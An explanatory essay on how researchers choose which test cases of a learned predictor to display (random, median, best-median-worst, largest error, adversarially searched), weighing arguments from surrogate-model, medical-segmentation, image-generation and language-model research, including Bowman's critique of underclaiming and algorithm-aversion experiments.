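# Showing a learned predictor's worst test case: the arguments for and against

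## Ways of choosing which test case to show

A learned predictor is a model that is fitted to data, not programmed by hand, and predicts an output from an input. Examples include image classifiers, language models, and surrogates, which are neural networks that engineers and physicists train as fast stand-ins for slow simulations. Researchers judge these models by their errors on a test set, and nearly every paper reports an average of those errors. Most papers also show a few individual cases, such as a scan with the predicted outline on it, a row of generated faces, or a predicted curve over the true one. Researchers disagree about how to choose these cases. Some show the case with the largest error so that nobody can suspect them of picking a flattering one. Others object that this case is atypical, that its reference answer is often wrong, and that readers easily mistake it for a verdict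 on the whole model.

### Held-out cases and their errors

A model can come close to memorising its training data, so its error on those data is a poor guide to its error on new data. Researchers therefore keep some cases, called held-out or test cases, out of training and measure error on these alone. *Using Deep Operators to Create Spatio-temporal Surrogates for Dynamical Systems under Uncertainty* (2025), which studies surrogates for a cable-stayed bridge in an earthquake, uses the usual split, with 60% of the simulated earthquakes for training, 20% for validation (which is used to decide, for example, when to stop training) and the remaining 20% for testing.

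When data are scarce, cross-validation lets every case be used for both training and testing. *HippoMamba* (2026), which presents a model that outlines the hippocampus in brain scans, divides 260 labelled scans into five groups of 52. The researchers trained five models, each on four groups, and tested each on the remaining group. For each model, they kept the training checkpoint that scored best on its test scans, so they expect their results to be slightly optimistic.

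Each held-out case gets its own error. For a surrogate, this is usually a relative difference in percent. In medical segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or a tumour, the common measure is the Dice score. It is twice the overlap of the predicted and reference regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), so the worst case has the lowest score.

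Image generators are an exception because a single generated image has no error to measure. A portrait of a person who does not exist has no correct version to compare it with, so researchers instead score large batches of images by their statistical distance from real ones. Without an error for each image, they can't rank the images to find the median or the worst. This is probably why the debate in that field has been about whether to show random or hand-picked samples.

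Single test cases are worth showing alongside averages because an average gives the size of the error but not its form. *The Cost-Accuracy Trade-Off In Operator Learning With Neural Networks* (2022) compares four kinds of network on four physics problems. On a fluid-flow problem, all four captured the main features, but one produced visibly grainier fields than the others because it predicts the field point by point.

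### Favourites, and samples labelled "uncurated"

In the oldest method, the author follows no set rule and picks a case that supports the point. A critic of the model may therefore cherry-pick an unfavourable case. Authors rarely label such a figure "cherry-picked" and usually call it "representative". For example, *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (2026) reports a test on 51 CT scans and shows one "representative" overlay without explaining how it was chosen.

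A scan described as "representative" may well be typical, but the word has several meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, draw on the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, who classified its uses in 1979. Some writers mean a random draw, some a typical case, and some a sample that covers every kind of case. Others mean nothing that can be checked and use the word to lend weight to a claim.

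Drawing cases at random prevents the author from choosing which ones to show, and researchers have advertised this practice in generative-image papers from early on. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a method in which one network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. The caption under its sample images includes the sentence "Samples are fair random draws, not cherry-picked."

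Later papers shortened this to "uncurated". Nobody picks the images in an uncurated set, but they can still come from different settings than the paper's scores. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, which introduced the face generator StyleGAN, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) printed an "uncurated set of images" made with the truncation trick, a setting that avoids the extreme regions of the space the generator samples from. They disclosed this in the caption, and added that they had computed all their scores without the trick.

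Some current captions close that gap. *PixelMoE* (2026) notes that its "uncurated" samples use the same sampling settings as the reported scores. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) gives the strength of guidance, which pushes each image towards its class label. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) shows 48 images per model and describes them as "randomly selected without quality filtering" instead of "uncurated".

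The label can also be wrong. In an appendix, *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) describes its grids as "curated rather than random", because 16 images were drawn for each class and, for most classes, four of them were selected. The captions of the same grids, though, begin with "Uncurated samples". The captions must be a mistake, and they will mislead a reader who looks only at the figures.

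Stating the seed lets readers check a claim that examples were drawn at random. The seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and anyone who enters the same seed gets the same draw. The galleries in *The FID Lottery* (2026) use six fixed seeds across eight versions of a generator, so each row starts from the same noise and the author can't give one version luckier samples. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) goes further by listing seeds and sampling orders that "let a reader draw the same images again". Those draws select images for an experiment, but the same method would work for a figure. An author could still try fifty seeds and publish the luckiest. The seeds in the second paper look like dates (20261030 is one), which leaves fewer to choose from.

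### The middle of the errors, and trios

When test cases do have errors, an author can rank the cases by error and show the middle one. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026) concerns surveys that map the ground from an aircraft. It tests its surrogate on 125 soundings and prints one, with the caption "The median sounding, surrogate dashed and forward solver solid." This shows the reader typical performance but none of the better or worse cases.

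Ranking has an advantage over choosing a typical case by eye, because people disagree about what is typical. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, showed 50 people the same grids of nine images from one class. People agreed on the least representative image 80% of the time but on the most representative image 27% of the time, where chance would give 11%. They were judging images rather than a model's errors, but an author choosing a "typical" result by eye faces much the same task.

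Many surrogate papers print the best, median and worst cases side by side. The caption in *A PDE-theory-guided neural operator and the long-time relaxation* (2026), a paper on a surrogate for a fluid-dynamics problem, identifies the samples as those with "the smallest, median and largest" error among 1,000 and gives the errors as 0.0027%, 0.0070% and 0.054%. The 2022 comparison of four networks prints only the median and worst cases.

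Some medical papers use milder selection rules. *HippoMamba* shows the scans closest to the 90th, 50th and 10th percentiles of the Dice score, chosen this way "rather than by visual inspection". Their scores were 0.93, 0.89 and 0.84, and about 26 of the 260 scans did worse than the "lower" example. *Automated segmentation of pediatric neuroblastoma on multi-modal MRI* (2025), which reports on a competition to outline childhood tumours, shows the patients with the highest and the lowest *non-zero* Dice scores. A score of zero means that the model missed the tumour entirely, so this rule leaves out the cases that would worry a doctor most. There is a practical excuse, since a complete miss gives no overlap to look at.

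### The largest error

The observed worst case is the held-out case with the largest error among the n cases tested. The bridge study defends showing it on the grounds that a surrogate is "only as good, and as trustworthy, as its 'worst' case prediction". Its researchers ranked 600 test earthquakes by the error averaged over 26 sensors on the bridge deck and plotted earthquake 108, the worst for their preferred model. The error was 12% at one of the two sensors they plotted and 47% at the other, which was close to a pier, where the bridge hardly moves.

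Averaging over sensors affects which case this rule picks. When the team retrained the model on longer earthquakes, the worst case had a mean error of 29%, not much above the 22% mean over all cases. Its error at the pier sensor was above 98%, but the model's average error at that sensor was 97%. A reader who saw only the pier curve would blame the earthquake for the model's poor predictions at that location.

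A ranked list extends the rule from one case to many. Its best-known form is the "top losses" view, which Jeremy Howard taught in a popular course built on fastai, a library for training neural networks. Loss is the error measure that training is meant to reduce. Laghumavarapu and Paul, in *Plotting top loss images while training models*, credit Howard's lectures for the technique and describe it as plotting the images "that cause the model to incur high losses". They applied it to training images to debug the data, and found wrong labels and pictures that also confuse people.

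A list of worst cases can be made without reference answers. *In search of truth* (2025) ran six anatomy-segmentation models on the same scans, measured how far each strayed from the region on which all six agreed, and prioritized the largest deviations for visual inspection. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) selected several failures by finding the most common confusions between classes, three of them for a bird classifier, and then drawing three examples of each at random. This method yields typical failures rather than the extreme ones in a top-losses list.

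All of these rules choose from cases gathered without regard to the model's weaknesses. A searched worst case comes from a search over admissible conditions, meaning any input the predictor is supposed to handle. For image classifiers, the standard search starts from an ordinary image and looks for a small change that worsens the prediction. Carlini and colleagues describe two versions. One uses the model's gradients to raise the loss, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The other looks for the smallest change that flips the predicted class.

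A search for large errors can also happen by accident. Jha (2023), in *Residual-Based Error Corrector Operator to Enhance Accuracy and Reliability*, used a surrogate inside an optimiser, a program that tries many designs to find the best. Training keeps a surrogate's average error low on inputs like those in the training data, but an optimiser can try inputs unlike them. Jha found errors as high as 80%. With a correction step that uses the underlying equations, the errors stayed below 7%.

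The true worst case is the largest error the model can make on any admissible input. The observed and searched worst cases give only lower bounds on it, because each is an error the model has been found to make, and testing alone cannot give an upper bound.

### One predictor under every rule

An invented predictor makes the rules easy to compare. Suppose that its percentage errors are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. The median error is 1% and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.843, so that

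error = 1% × exp(0.843 z), with z a standard normal random number.

The mean error is then exp(0.843² / 2), or about 1.4%. It exceeds the median because a few large errors pull it up. The 0.95 quantile, the error that 95% of cases stay below, is 4%, and the 0.99 quantile is 7%. Somebody tests this predictor on 1,000 held-out cases and reports the results.

| Rule | What the reader would typically see |
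|---|---|
| Author's favourite | Whatever the author likes; about 28 of the 1,000 cases have errors below 0.2% |
| One random draw | Half the time an error between 0.6% and 1.8%; one time in twenty, more than 4% |
| Median-error case | 1% |
| Cases at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of error | 0.3%, 1% and 2.9% |
| Best, median and worst | 0.07%, 1% and 15% |
| Observed worst case | 15% |
| Ten largest errors | A list running from 15% down to 7% |
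| Searched worst case | No figure follows from the distribution; it depends on the inputs and the search |

The 15% is a typical value, and it would rise with a larger test set. Every row describes the same predictor, so an author could honestly print an error of 0.07% or one two hundred times as large. Small departures from a selection rule also change what the reader sees. If an author draws 16 cases at random and prints them all, there is a 56% chance that at least one has an error above 4%. If the author prints only the best four of those, the reader will typically see errors between 0.2% and 0.5%, all below the median.

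The example has a fairly long tail by the standards of physics surrogates. Its worst error is 15 times its median, compared with about eight times for the fluid-dynamics trio above. *Millisecond-Scale Neural Operator Surrogates for Double-Null Free-Boundary Grad-Shafranov Equilibria* (2026), on the magnetic fields that confine plasma in fusion devices, reports a mean error of 0.052% and a median of 0.046% over 500 test cases, with more than 95% of cases below 0.12%. Its 95th percentile is therefore at most 2.6 times its median, compared with four times in the example.

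Researchers who debate which test case to show take one of three positions. Some favor the observed worst case, because the author cannot have picked it to make the model look good. Others favor typical cases, chosen at random or by median error, because they resemble what a user will usually get. A third group favors reporting the whole distribution of errors, including its quantiles and tail, because no single case can represent the full test set.

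## The argument for showing the worst case

Five arguments could support the bridge study's remark that a surrogate is only as trustworthy as its worst prediction. They differ a good deal in strength, and some are better arguments for showing bad cases in general than for showing the single worst one.

### A fixed rule leaves nothing to pick

An author who must show the test case with the largest error can't pick a favourite instead. This matters because an author who is free to choose which results to show can mislead readers badly, even if every number is accurate.

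*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) includes a mock results section, with real numbers, for a method called "FQT". The archive is a public collection of data sets for classifying time series, such as heartbeat recordings, and it then held 85 of them. The simplest baseline gives each new series the class of the closest training series, comparing the two point by point. FQT, short for First Quarter Truncation, is the same baseline with the first 25% of every series removed. The mock section presents it as a rival method that beats the baseline on all of 20 data sets, lowering the error rate by between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points.

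If a win means an improvement of at least one percentage point, FQT wins on 19 of the archive's 85 data sets and draws or loses on the other 66. On one data set, its accuracy drops by 23 points. The mock table shows 20 data sets, including all 19 wins. From about 2006 to 2011, the archive's maintainers tried to prevent such selective reporting by requiring anyone who wanted the data to pledge informally to test on all of it. They suspect that some people who broke the pledge avoided citing the archive so that nobody would notice.

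Selecting which data sets to report can make real methods look better too. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 data sets and looked for the subsets that favored each method. With four data sets, about as many as most papers in the field use, 46% of the methods could be made to rank first and 77% could be made to rank in the top three. Using six data sets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two standard classifiers, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression, on 66 data sets. Gradient-boosted trees did better on average, but someone who chose which data sets to report could lead readers to the opposite conclusion.

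All three papers are about choosing data sets. An author who prints a single test case has even more freedom to choose, because there are hundreds or thousands of cases.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem closely related to whether a reader could later detect that an author had cherry-picked a test case. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a model's decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have led to approval. One decision usually has many such explanations, so a bank whose model relies on gender can give one about income and withhold the rest.

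Hinns and colleagues generated explanations that avoided sex, relationship and marital status, and asked whether an auditor with the code and the random seeds would notice. That depended on the selection criterion the provider claimed to have used. If the provider claimed to pick the explanation closest to the person's actual data, the auditor could rerun the code and see that closer ones existed. If the claimed criterion was changing the fewest features, none of the first ten cases revealed the restriction, and only 8 of the first 100 did. The researchers also paired restricted runs with unrestricted ones that used the same seeds, and in 25 of 100 pairs the restricted run changed fewer features on average. A provider can also look at the explanations first and then announce whichever criterion ranks its preferred one highest. The researchers conclude that standard, reproducible procedures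 are a better safeguard than detection after the fact.

This is a strong reason to fix the rule in advance, but the rule need not be "show the largest error". A random draw with a published seed is also a fixed rule, but an author can try many seeds and publish the luckiest, and the choice of seed can make a large difference. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) examined the effect of testing coding agents on a random part of a benchmark to save money. With 5% of the benchmark, the worst-case error was 20% to 22% for a typical draw and 47% to 48% for the unluckiest seed. Choosing the largest error requires no seed, so anyone with the list of errors will find the same case unless there is a tie.

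Under the worst-case rule, the author still chooses the metric and the test set. *Using Deep Operators to Create Spatio-temporal Surrogates for Dynamical Systems under Uncertainty*, the bridge study, ranked its test earthquakes by relative error, which divides each error by the size of the true movement. Movement at the sensors near the piers is about a tenth of that at the other sensors plotted, so small absolute errors there become large relative ones. Ranking by absolute error would have given the sensors near the piers much less weight and might have picked a different earthquake. An author can also choose easier or fewer test cases. The rule therefore removes discretion only if the author settles the metric and the test set before seeing any errors.

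### Every other tested case did at least as well

The second argument is that the worst case bounds the error on every tested case. If the largest of n errors is M, all n are at most M. This holds for any distribution of errors and doesn't rely on probability. A median case shows only that half the cases did at least as well, and a random case gives no such guarantee.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fourier Neural Operators with Least-Squares Readout Refit*, trained surrogates to predict the shape of an elastic membrane stretched over a rough obstacle, and tested them on 8,000 new obstacles. One network had a mean error of 0.077% and a largest error of 0.42%. A reader who sees the largest error knows that none of the 8,000 predictions was off by more than that. When the researchers recalculated the network's final layer by least squares, the mean error fell to 0.064%, but the largest stayed at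 0.42%. They had expected something like this, since least squares improves the overall fit and does not target the worst case.

The bound is useful when it lies close to the other errors. The invented predictor in the previous section has a worst error of 15% and a median of 1%, so the bound is true but gives little information about the other 999 cases. For a classifier scored only as right or wrong, the bound gives no information once the classifier has made one mistake. The worst case is then a wrong answer, and every other case did "at least as well" even if the classifier got all of them wrong.

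The bound also applies only to the metric used for the ranking. Zhu and Wang warn that a predicted membrane can have a small overall error and still touch the obstacle in visibly wrong places. They therefore also measured the overlap between the predicted and true contact regions, but they report only the average, which was 0.997 out of 1 for the network above. Readers get a bound on the error in shape but not on the error in contact, even though contact is what makes the problem hard.

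The bound also doesn't cover cases that nobody tested. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, measured how far beyond it a search could get. They studied 120 neural networks with layers that ran on simulated optical hardware. A real device never matches its design exactly, so they described each device by 32 settings, such as the tilt or focus of an optical layer, that could vary within set tolerances. For each network they drew 1,000 devices at random, averaged each device's error over the test inputs, and recorded the highest average. Then they searched for a worse device within the same tolerances.

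For all 120 networks, the search found a larger error than the worst among the 1,000 random devices, by a factor of 1.06 to 2.71. When the team drew 100,000 random devices for four of the networks, the worst error was still only 47% to 68% of the one the search had found. The team chose the tolerances as representative values and built no hardware, so the exact factors may not carry over to other predictors. But the result shows that the worst error observed can be much smaller than the true worst case, even after a lot of testing.

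### A small average can include very large errors

In a test of 1,000 cases, a single error of 100% adds only 0.1 percentage points to the mean error, which few readers would notice.

Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, criticise much of the literature on surrogates for concentrating on average behaviour and neglecting the tails. They studied heat conduction in a flat region whose edges stay at 700 K. Four random numbers determine the pattern of heat sources inside, through a formula with powers up to the sixth, so modest changes in those numbers can produce very different temperatures. In the harder of two versions, the peak temperature averaged 758 K over 2,000 random samples but reached 1,109 K in the hottest sample.

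Wade and Teferra compared three networks, each trained on 400 samples and tested on the same 1,500 others. The first was trained on temperatures computed by a conventional solver. The second had the same design but was trained without solutions, using a penalty for violating the heat equation. The third, a DeepONet, was also trained on the equation, but it processes the heat source and the position in separate subnetworks. For every test case, Wade and Teferra recorded the largest temperature error anywhere in the region. The table gives the results for the harder version.

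| Network | Mean error | Largest error | Largest ÷ mean | Cases off by more than about 25 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on solver output | 1.70 K | 60.0 K | 35 | 14 |
| Trained on the heat equation | 1.89 K | 29.5 K | 16 | 4 |
| DeepONet, trained on the heat equation | 9.08 K | 210.9 K | 23 | 153 |

The paper labels the means as percentages, but they are almost certainly in kelvin. It reports the second network's worst error as 15.6 times its mean error, a ratio that matches the figures only if both are in the same unit.

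The first two rows are the best evidence for this argument. The network trained on solver output has a slightly lower mean error, but its largest error is twice the other network's, and it is off by more than 25 K in 14 cases, compared with 4 for the other. Someone who saw only the means would choose the network that is more likely to miss a hot spot badly.

The DeepONet is an even starker example. Its mean relative error over the whole region was 0.56%, in line with a published result for a similar network on another problem, but its largest error was 211 K. The percentage is small partly because relative error is divided by the temperature, which is always around 700 K or higher, so an error of 7 K counts as 1% or less.

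Zhu and Wang's membrane results show the same effect on a smaller scale. Two of their network designs had nearly equal mean errors, 0.077% and 0.079%, but their largest errors were 0.42% and 0.95%.

Wade and Teferra also traced the large errors to high peak temperatures. In the milder version of the problem, the worst-predicted sample peaked 17 K above anything in the training data, and the network predicted only 5.7 K of that rise. Giving difficult samples more weight in training did not help. In the harder version, with 200 training samples, it lowered the largest training error but raised the largest test error from 77 K to 97 K. However, they found the link to temperature by plotting the errors of all 1,500 test cases against peak temperature, and a single worst case would have been much weaker evidence for it.

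These are reasons not to report an average alone, but they don't require printing the worst case, since a column of largest errors or a tail average would have warned readers just as well. A picture also shows the form of the error, such as a flattened temperature peak. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026), which compares surrogates with conventional solvers, shows the distribution of errors, the case with the largest error and a median case in one figure. The figure covers a problem where the mean error was moderate but the upper tail was substantial. The paper warns that errors in that tail could spoil a design optimisation. They would also be hard to catch in use, because this surrogate predicts only a quantity on a surface, so users can't readily check its output against the full equations.

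### A failure is more surprising than a success

Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂ p bits. For a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives

success: −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.014 bits

failure: −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits

One failure therefore carries as much information as about 460 successes. Failures make up only 1% of the cases but account for 82% of the average information per case.

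In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, a position paper on machine learning in medicine, Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) make the related claim that a patient's features may carry far more information about the outcome in rare cases than in common ones. They state this as an inequality but neither derive nor measure it.

The bits correspond to something useful when the case is chosen at random. Suppose a reader can't decide whether a model's accuracy is 99% or 98%. A success on a randomly drawn case raises the odds in favour of 99% by about 1% (a factor of 0.99/0.98), while a failure halves them.

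This no longer holds once the author promises to show the worst case. Among 1,000 test cases, a model with 99% accuracy will produce at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. The reader already expected a failure, so seeing one provides about 0.00006 bits of information, compared with 6.6 bits for a failure in a randomly chosen case. A reader who still halves the odds is treating a selected case as a random one. The displayed case can still be informative, but only through its details, such as the input and the size of the error.

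Surprise also depends only on frequency. A failure caused by a typing error in the reference answers has the same 6.6 bits of surprise as one in which the model mistook a tumour for healthy tissue. The measure leaves out what caused the failure, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could fix it. A more modest version of the argument avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on measuring surprise. A developer is more likely to find something to repair by looking at a failure than by looking at another success. This is the reasoning behind the top-losses view in fastai.

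### Rare errors can cost the most

The harm a model does depends on how often each kind of error happens and how harmful each one is. If some errors are far more harmful than others, a rare kind can account for most of the harm.

*Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a self-driving car. Its test set has a million images of ordinary road and one with a baby in front of the car. A policy of always driving on is right 99.9999% of the time. The worst-case rule would show the image with the baby, because it is the only one the policy gets wrong. But this depends on the test set including that image, and some failures are too rare for a test set to contain.

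The researchers built an "adversarial examiner", a program that uses the model's earlier results to choose new test images, searching for ones that make it fail. They tried it on classifiers of computer-drawn objects from 55 classes. For each class, they took the object that the classifier recognised most confidently and let the examiner adjust nine conditions, such as lighting and viewpoint. A ResNet34, a standard image classifier of the time, initially gave the correct class an average probability of 69%. After 500 steps, this had fallen to 13%.

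That figure depends heavily on the examiner. The 13% came from one based on reinforcement learning, which had achieved almost nothing after 100 steps. A second examiner, based on a different search method, made faster progress at first but got the classifier down only to 46%. To check that the examiner found real weaknesses, the researchers trained a classifier without any views from above or below, and the examiner found both gaps. They also ran the search in reverse, looking for the conditions that suited the model best, and ended with a view of a piano that the classifier recognised with 100% confidence. An author can therefore use a search to find either a flattering case or an alarming one.

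In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) searched through simple computer-generated scenes with known exact answers and found severe failures in leading vision models. They also trained their own models, partly on difficult scenes found by search. Compared with training on random scenes alone, this reduced the largest error their strongest search found by a factor of about 2.1, averaged over the tasks.

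Nugent and Deng point out that a worst-case error is meaningful only if every scene the search can reach has an answer that can be determined from the image. Otherwise the search will end at an ambiguous image. They designed their scenes to prevent this, for example by not letting furniture hide so much of a chair that nobody could tell what it was. They don't claim to have found the true worst case, although their strongest search on the models they trained used 150 million queries.

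Searches like these find large errors, but they don't establish how often such errors would occur in practice or how much harm they would do. Medicine offers clearer examples of the harm. Azhir and colleagues describe a healthy 23-year-old who took an antibiotic for acne and developed a rare lung reaction to it. Her lungs began to fail, and her doctors had to consider a transplant. The hospital's warning system, trained mostly on lung failure due to sepsis, pneumonia and injury, never raised an alert.

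Azhir and colleagues blame the standard aim of training, which is to minimise the average loss. Each patient counts equally, so a condition that affects one patient in a thousand has about a thousandth of the influence. This is broadly right, but their formula overstates the effect because it ignores that a patient whom the model gets badly wrong usually influences training more than one whom it already gets right. The paper reports no experiment, so its only evidence is clinical examples. Some of these aren't very rare, such as a mutation found in 10% to 15% of patients with the most common type of lung cancer.

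They also do not recommend the worst case. They argue that training a model purely to do well in the worst case would be too conservative, since it could sacrifice performance on common conditions, and they call this the "reverse" fallacy. They propose reporting the gap in performance between common and rare cases. This measure compares groups, so it is closer to a worst-group score than to a picture of one patient.

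Another difficulty with using harm to justify showing the observed worst case is that the largest error needn't be the most harmful one. The bridge's piers, for example, have large relative errors but move very little. An author who took this argument seriously would rank test cases by harm instead of error, and would first have to decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Azhir and colleagues admit that no formula can settle this for rare diseases. They would leave it to panels of clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists, whose answers could reasonably differ between hospitals. Ranking by harm would therefore bring back some of the discretion that a fixed rule was supposed to remove.

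## The argument for showing typical cases

Readers who see one result from a model are likely to assume it is typical. If they do, the worst case will mislead them, and labeling it correctly only partly helps. Readers can't tell from the caption "worst of 1,000 cases" how much smaller the other 999 errors were. For the invented predictor described earlier, fewer than one case in a hundred has an error even half as large as the 15% shown. Another predictor could have the same worst error but a median error of 10% instead of 1%, and its figure would have the same caption.

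A reader can safely treat a randomly drawn test case as a sample of the predictor's results. The median case is nearly as safe, since half of the errors are larger and half are smaller. People who prefer typical cases can therefore agree that authors need a fixed rule for choosing which case to show, and still object to showing the worst one.

How much the objection matters depends on how readers respond to a failure. The evidence comes from researchers' citations of each other's negative results and from experiments in which people watched a model make mistakes.

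### Old failures cited against new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers who study language models often make them seem less capable than they are, which he calls underclaiming. His main example is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang on SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage of text. Jia and Liang wrote a simple program that altered the test examples in a way that fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people. The table compares the strongest system in their paper with two later models. The scores are F1, which measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the reference answer. A perfect match scores 100.

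| Test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First altered set | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second altered set | 50 | 72 | 77 |

In two years, the gap to a perfect score on the first altered set fell from 61 points to 31, though XLNet still scored 20 points lower on that set than on the ordinary questions. Despite this improvement, later papers kept citing the 2017 result, often without discussing which models had failed. An award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

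The original finding was sound, but it became misleading when other people repeated it without the details. A worst-case figure carries the same risk, because people can easily retell a striking failure and leave out the caption.

Slow publication makes this worse. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, it was two years. Anyone who surveys these papers will compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Old and new models can perform very differently. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

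All of these models are now obsolete. Today's leading language models are general-purpose and have largely solved many benchmarks much harder than SQuAD. Bowman's point about delay probably matters more now, because a three-year-old model is further behind the best ones than BERT was in 2021.

Delay alone is not a reason to prefer typical cases, though, because a median case from 2017 would be just as out of date as a worst case from 2017. In Bowman's view, failures are different because researchers deliberately repeat successes with each new generation of models but rarely retest failures. An old failure may therefore never be updated with a newer result.

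His remedy is a rule of thumb that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. An author could follow this rule and still print a worst case. The caption would be fuller, but that helps only readers who see it.

### Test sets made only of failures

Some test sets consist entirely of cases that a particular model got wrong. To build one, researchers have people write questions that the model answers live, and they usually reward the writers for questions it gets wrong.

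A model scores zero on a test set made up only of questions it gets wrong, whether it fails on 30% of ordinary questions or 0.1%. The score therefore doesn't show how often the model fails. Models that closely resemble it will also do very badly on the set, whatever their ability.

Selecting only failures can make a competent person look incompetent too. Human annotators often disagree about language questions that call for judgement, and the usual scoring counts the minority answer as an error. If someone collected only the questions on which one careful annotator disagreed with the majority, that annotator would score 0%. In his slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman argues that a technique that can give a score of zero to a person who plainly has some competence cannot give informative absolute scores, so he calls such scores "meaningless" as measures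 of what a model can do.

ANLI, a test set that measures whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contains only questions that a model got wrong. According to Bowman, one paper cited the ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation, and did not mention how the questions had been chosen. But such a set will include failures on negation if the model ever gets negation wrong, even if it usually gets it right.

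In his slides, Bowman still recommends these collections as a promising source of training data and as a way to analyse how models behave. (He also doubts that they can rank models fairly, which is a separate question.) For measuring ability, he recommends what he calls the slow and boring way, in which researchers decide which features of language matter, hire careful workers to collect a representative sample of them, and check every example. The resulting dataset can be small. Failures can suggest which features to include.

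An observed worst case is much like a failure-only test set with one member. The argument applies fully to a classifier, or to a language model marked right or wrong, because the figure would show a wrong answer whether the model is good or bad. It is weaker for a surrogate, because the largest test error at least sets an upper limit on the others.

### Pessimism as a strategy

Bowman thinks it is a mistake to prefer that a figure understate a model's abilities rather than overstate them. Some researchers may have this preference because a reader who underrates a model will at least not rely on it too much.

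Bowman argues that researchers who worry about the harm language models do, for example through bias in screening job applications, may be tempted to emphasise what the models can't do, in the hope that companies won't deploy them. But a model can be useful to the company that runs it and harmful to somebody else. A company that sees every day that the model works for its purposes has reason to doubt researchers who have told it that the model doesn't understand language. It may then ignore their warnings about bias, even if these are correct. Bowman adds that a field that plays down its own progress will be badly prepared for the effects of much more capable systems.

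This argument is plausible, but Bowman gives no example of a company that dismissed a warning for this reason. It also applies most clearly to sweeping claims, such as that a model has no understanding. A worst-case figure is narrow and true, so the company's trust would suffer only if it took the figure as a summary of the model and then found that the model did far better.

When Bowman put a draft of the paper online, commenters accepted many of his criticisms of individual papers but disputed his suggestion that researchers underclaim in a misguided attempt to counter hype. They blamed ordinary academic incentives, because a new method looks more impressive when existing methods look bad. One paper that Bowman criticised cited the 2017 failures to introduce a fix for them. It would be odd to fight hype by saying that language models can't do something and then present one that can. The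 commenters suspected that another paper, a broad review of attacks on models, repeated through carelessness a description that had been accurate some years earlier.

A commenter also gave a new example, Delphi, a model trained on a large set of ethical judgements. The Delphi paper reported that the model scored 91% while GPT-3 scored 52%, about the level of chance, but GPT-3 had received no examples of the unusual question format. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored about 84%. Bowman largely agreed with the commenters and conceded that his framing was too charitable to some of the authors.

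The commenters' explanation seems the better one for the cases they discuss. If the motive is to make a rival look bad, the danger is that an author will show a competitor's worst case in a figure next to a typical case of the new method. A fixed rule could select both cases, so a useful rule would have to require the same kind of case for every model in the comparison, ideally the same input.

### What people conclude after seeing a model err

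The best-known experiments on this question predate modern language models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The model was off by 23 percentiles on average, and the participants by 27.

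Before the main task, some participants saw the model's predictions for 15 students together with the true results. Others made their own predictions and saw the true results, did both, or skipped this stage. Everybody then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. A later study of 1,036 people recruited online had the same structure, but the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. The model's average error was about half the participants' (4.4 ranks compared with 8.3).

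*An example data analysis* reanalyzes the published data from the first study, and *Reproducing the original findings* does the same for the airline study. Both match the original results and give the number of people who chose the model.

| What participants saw before choosing | Student task: chose the model | Airline task: chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
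| Only their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Only the model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

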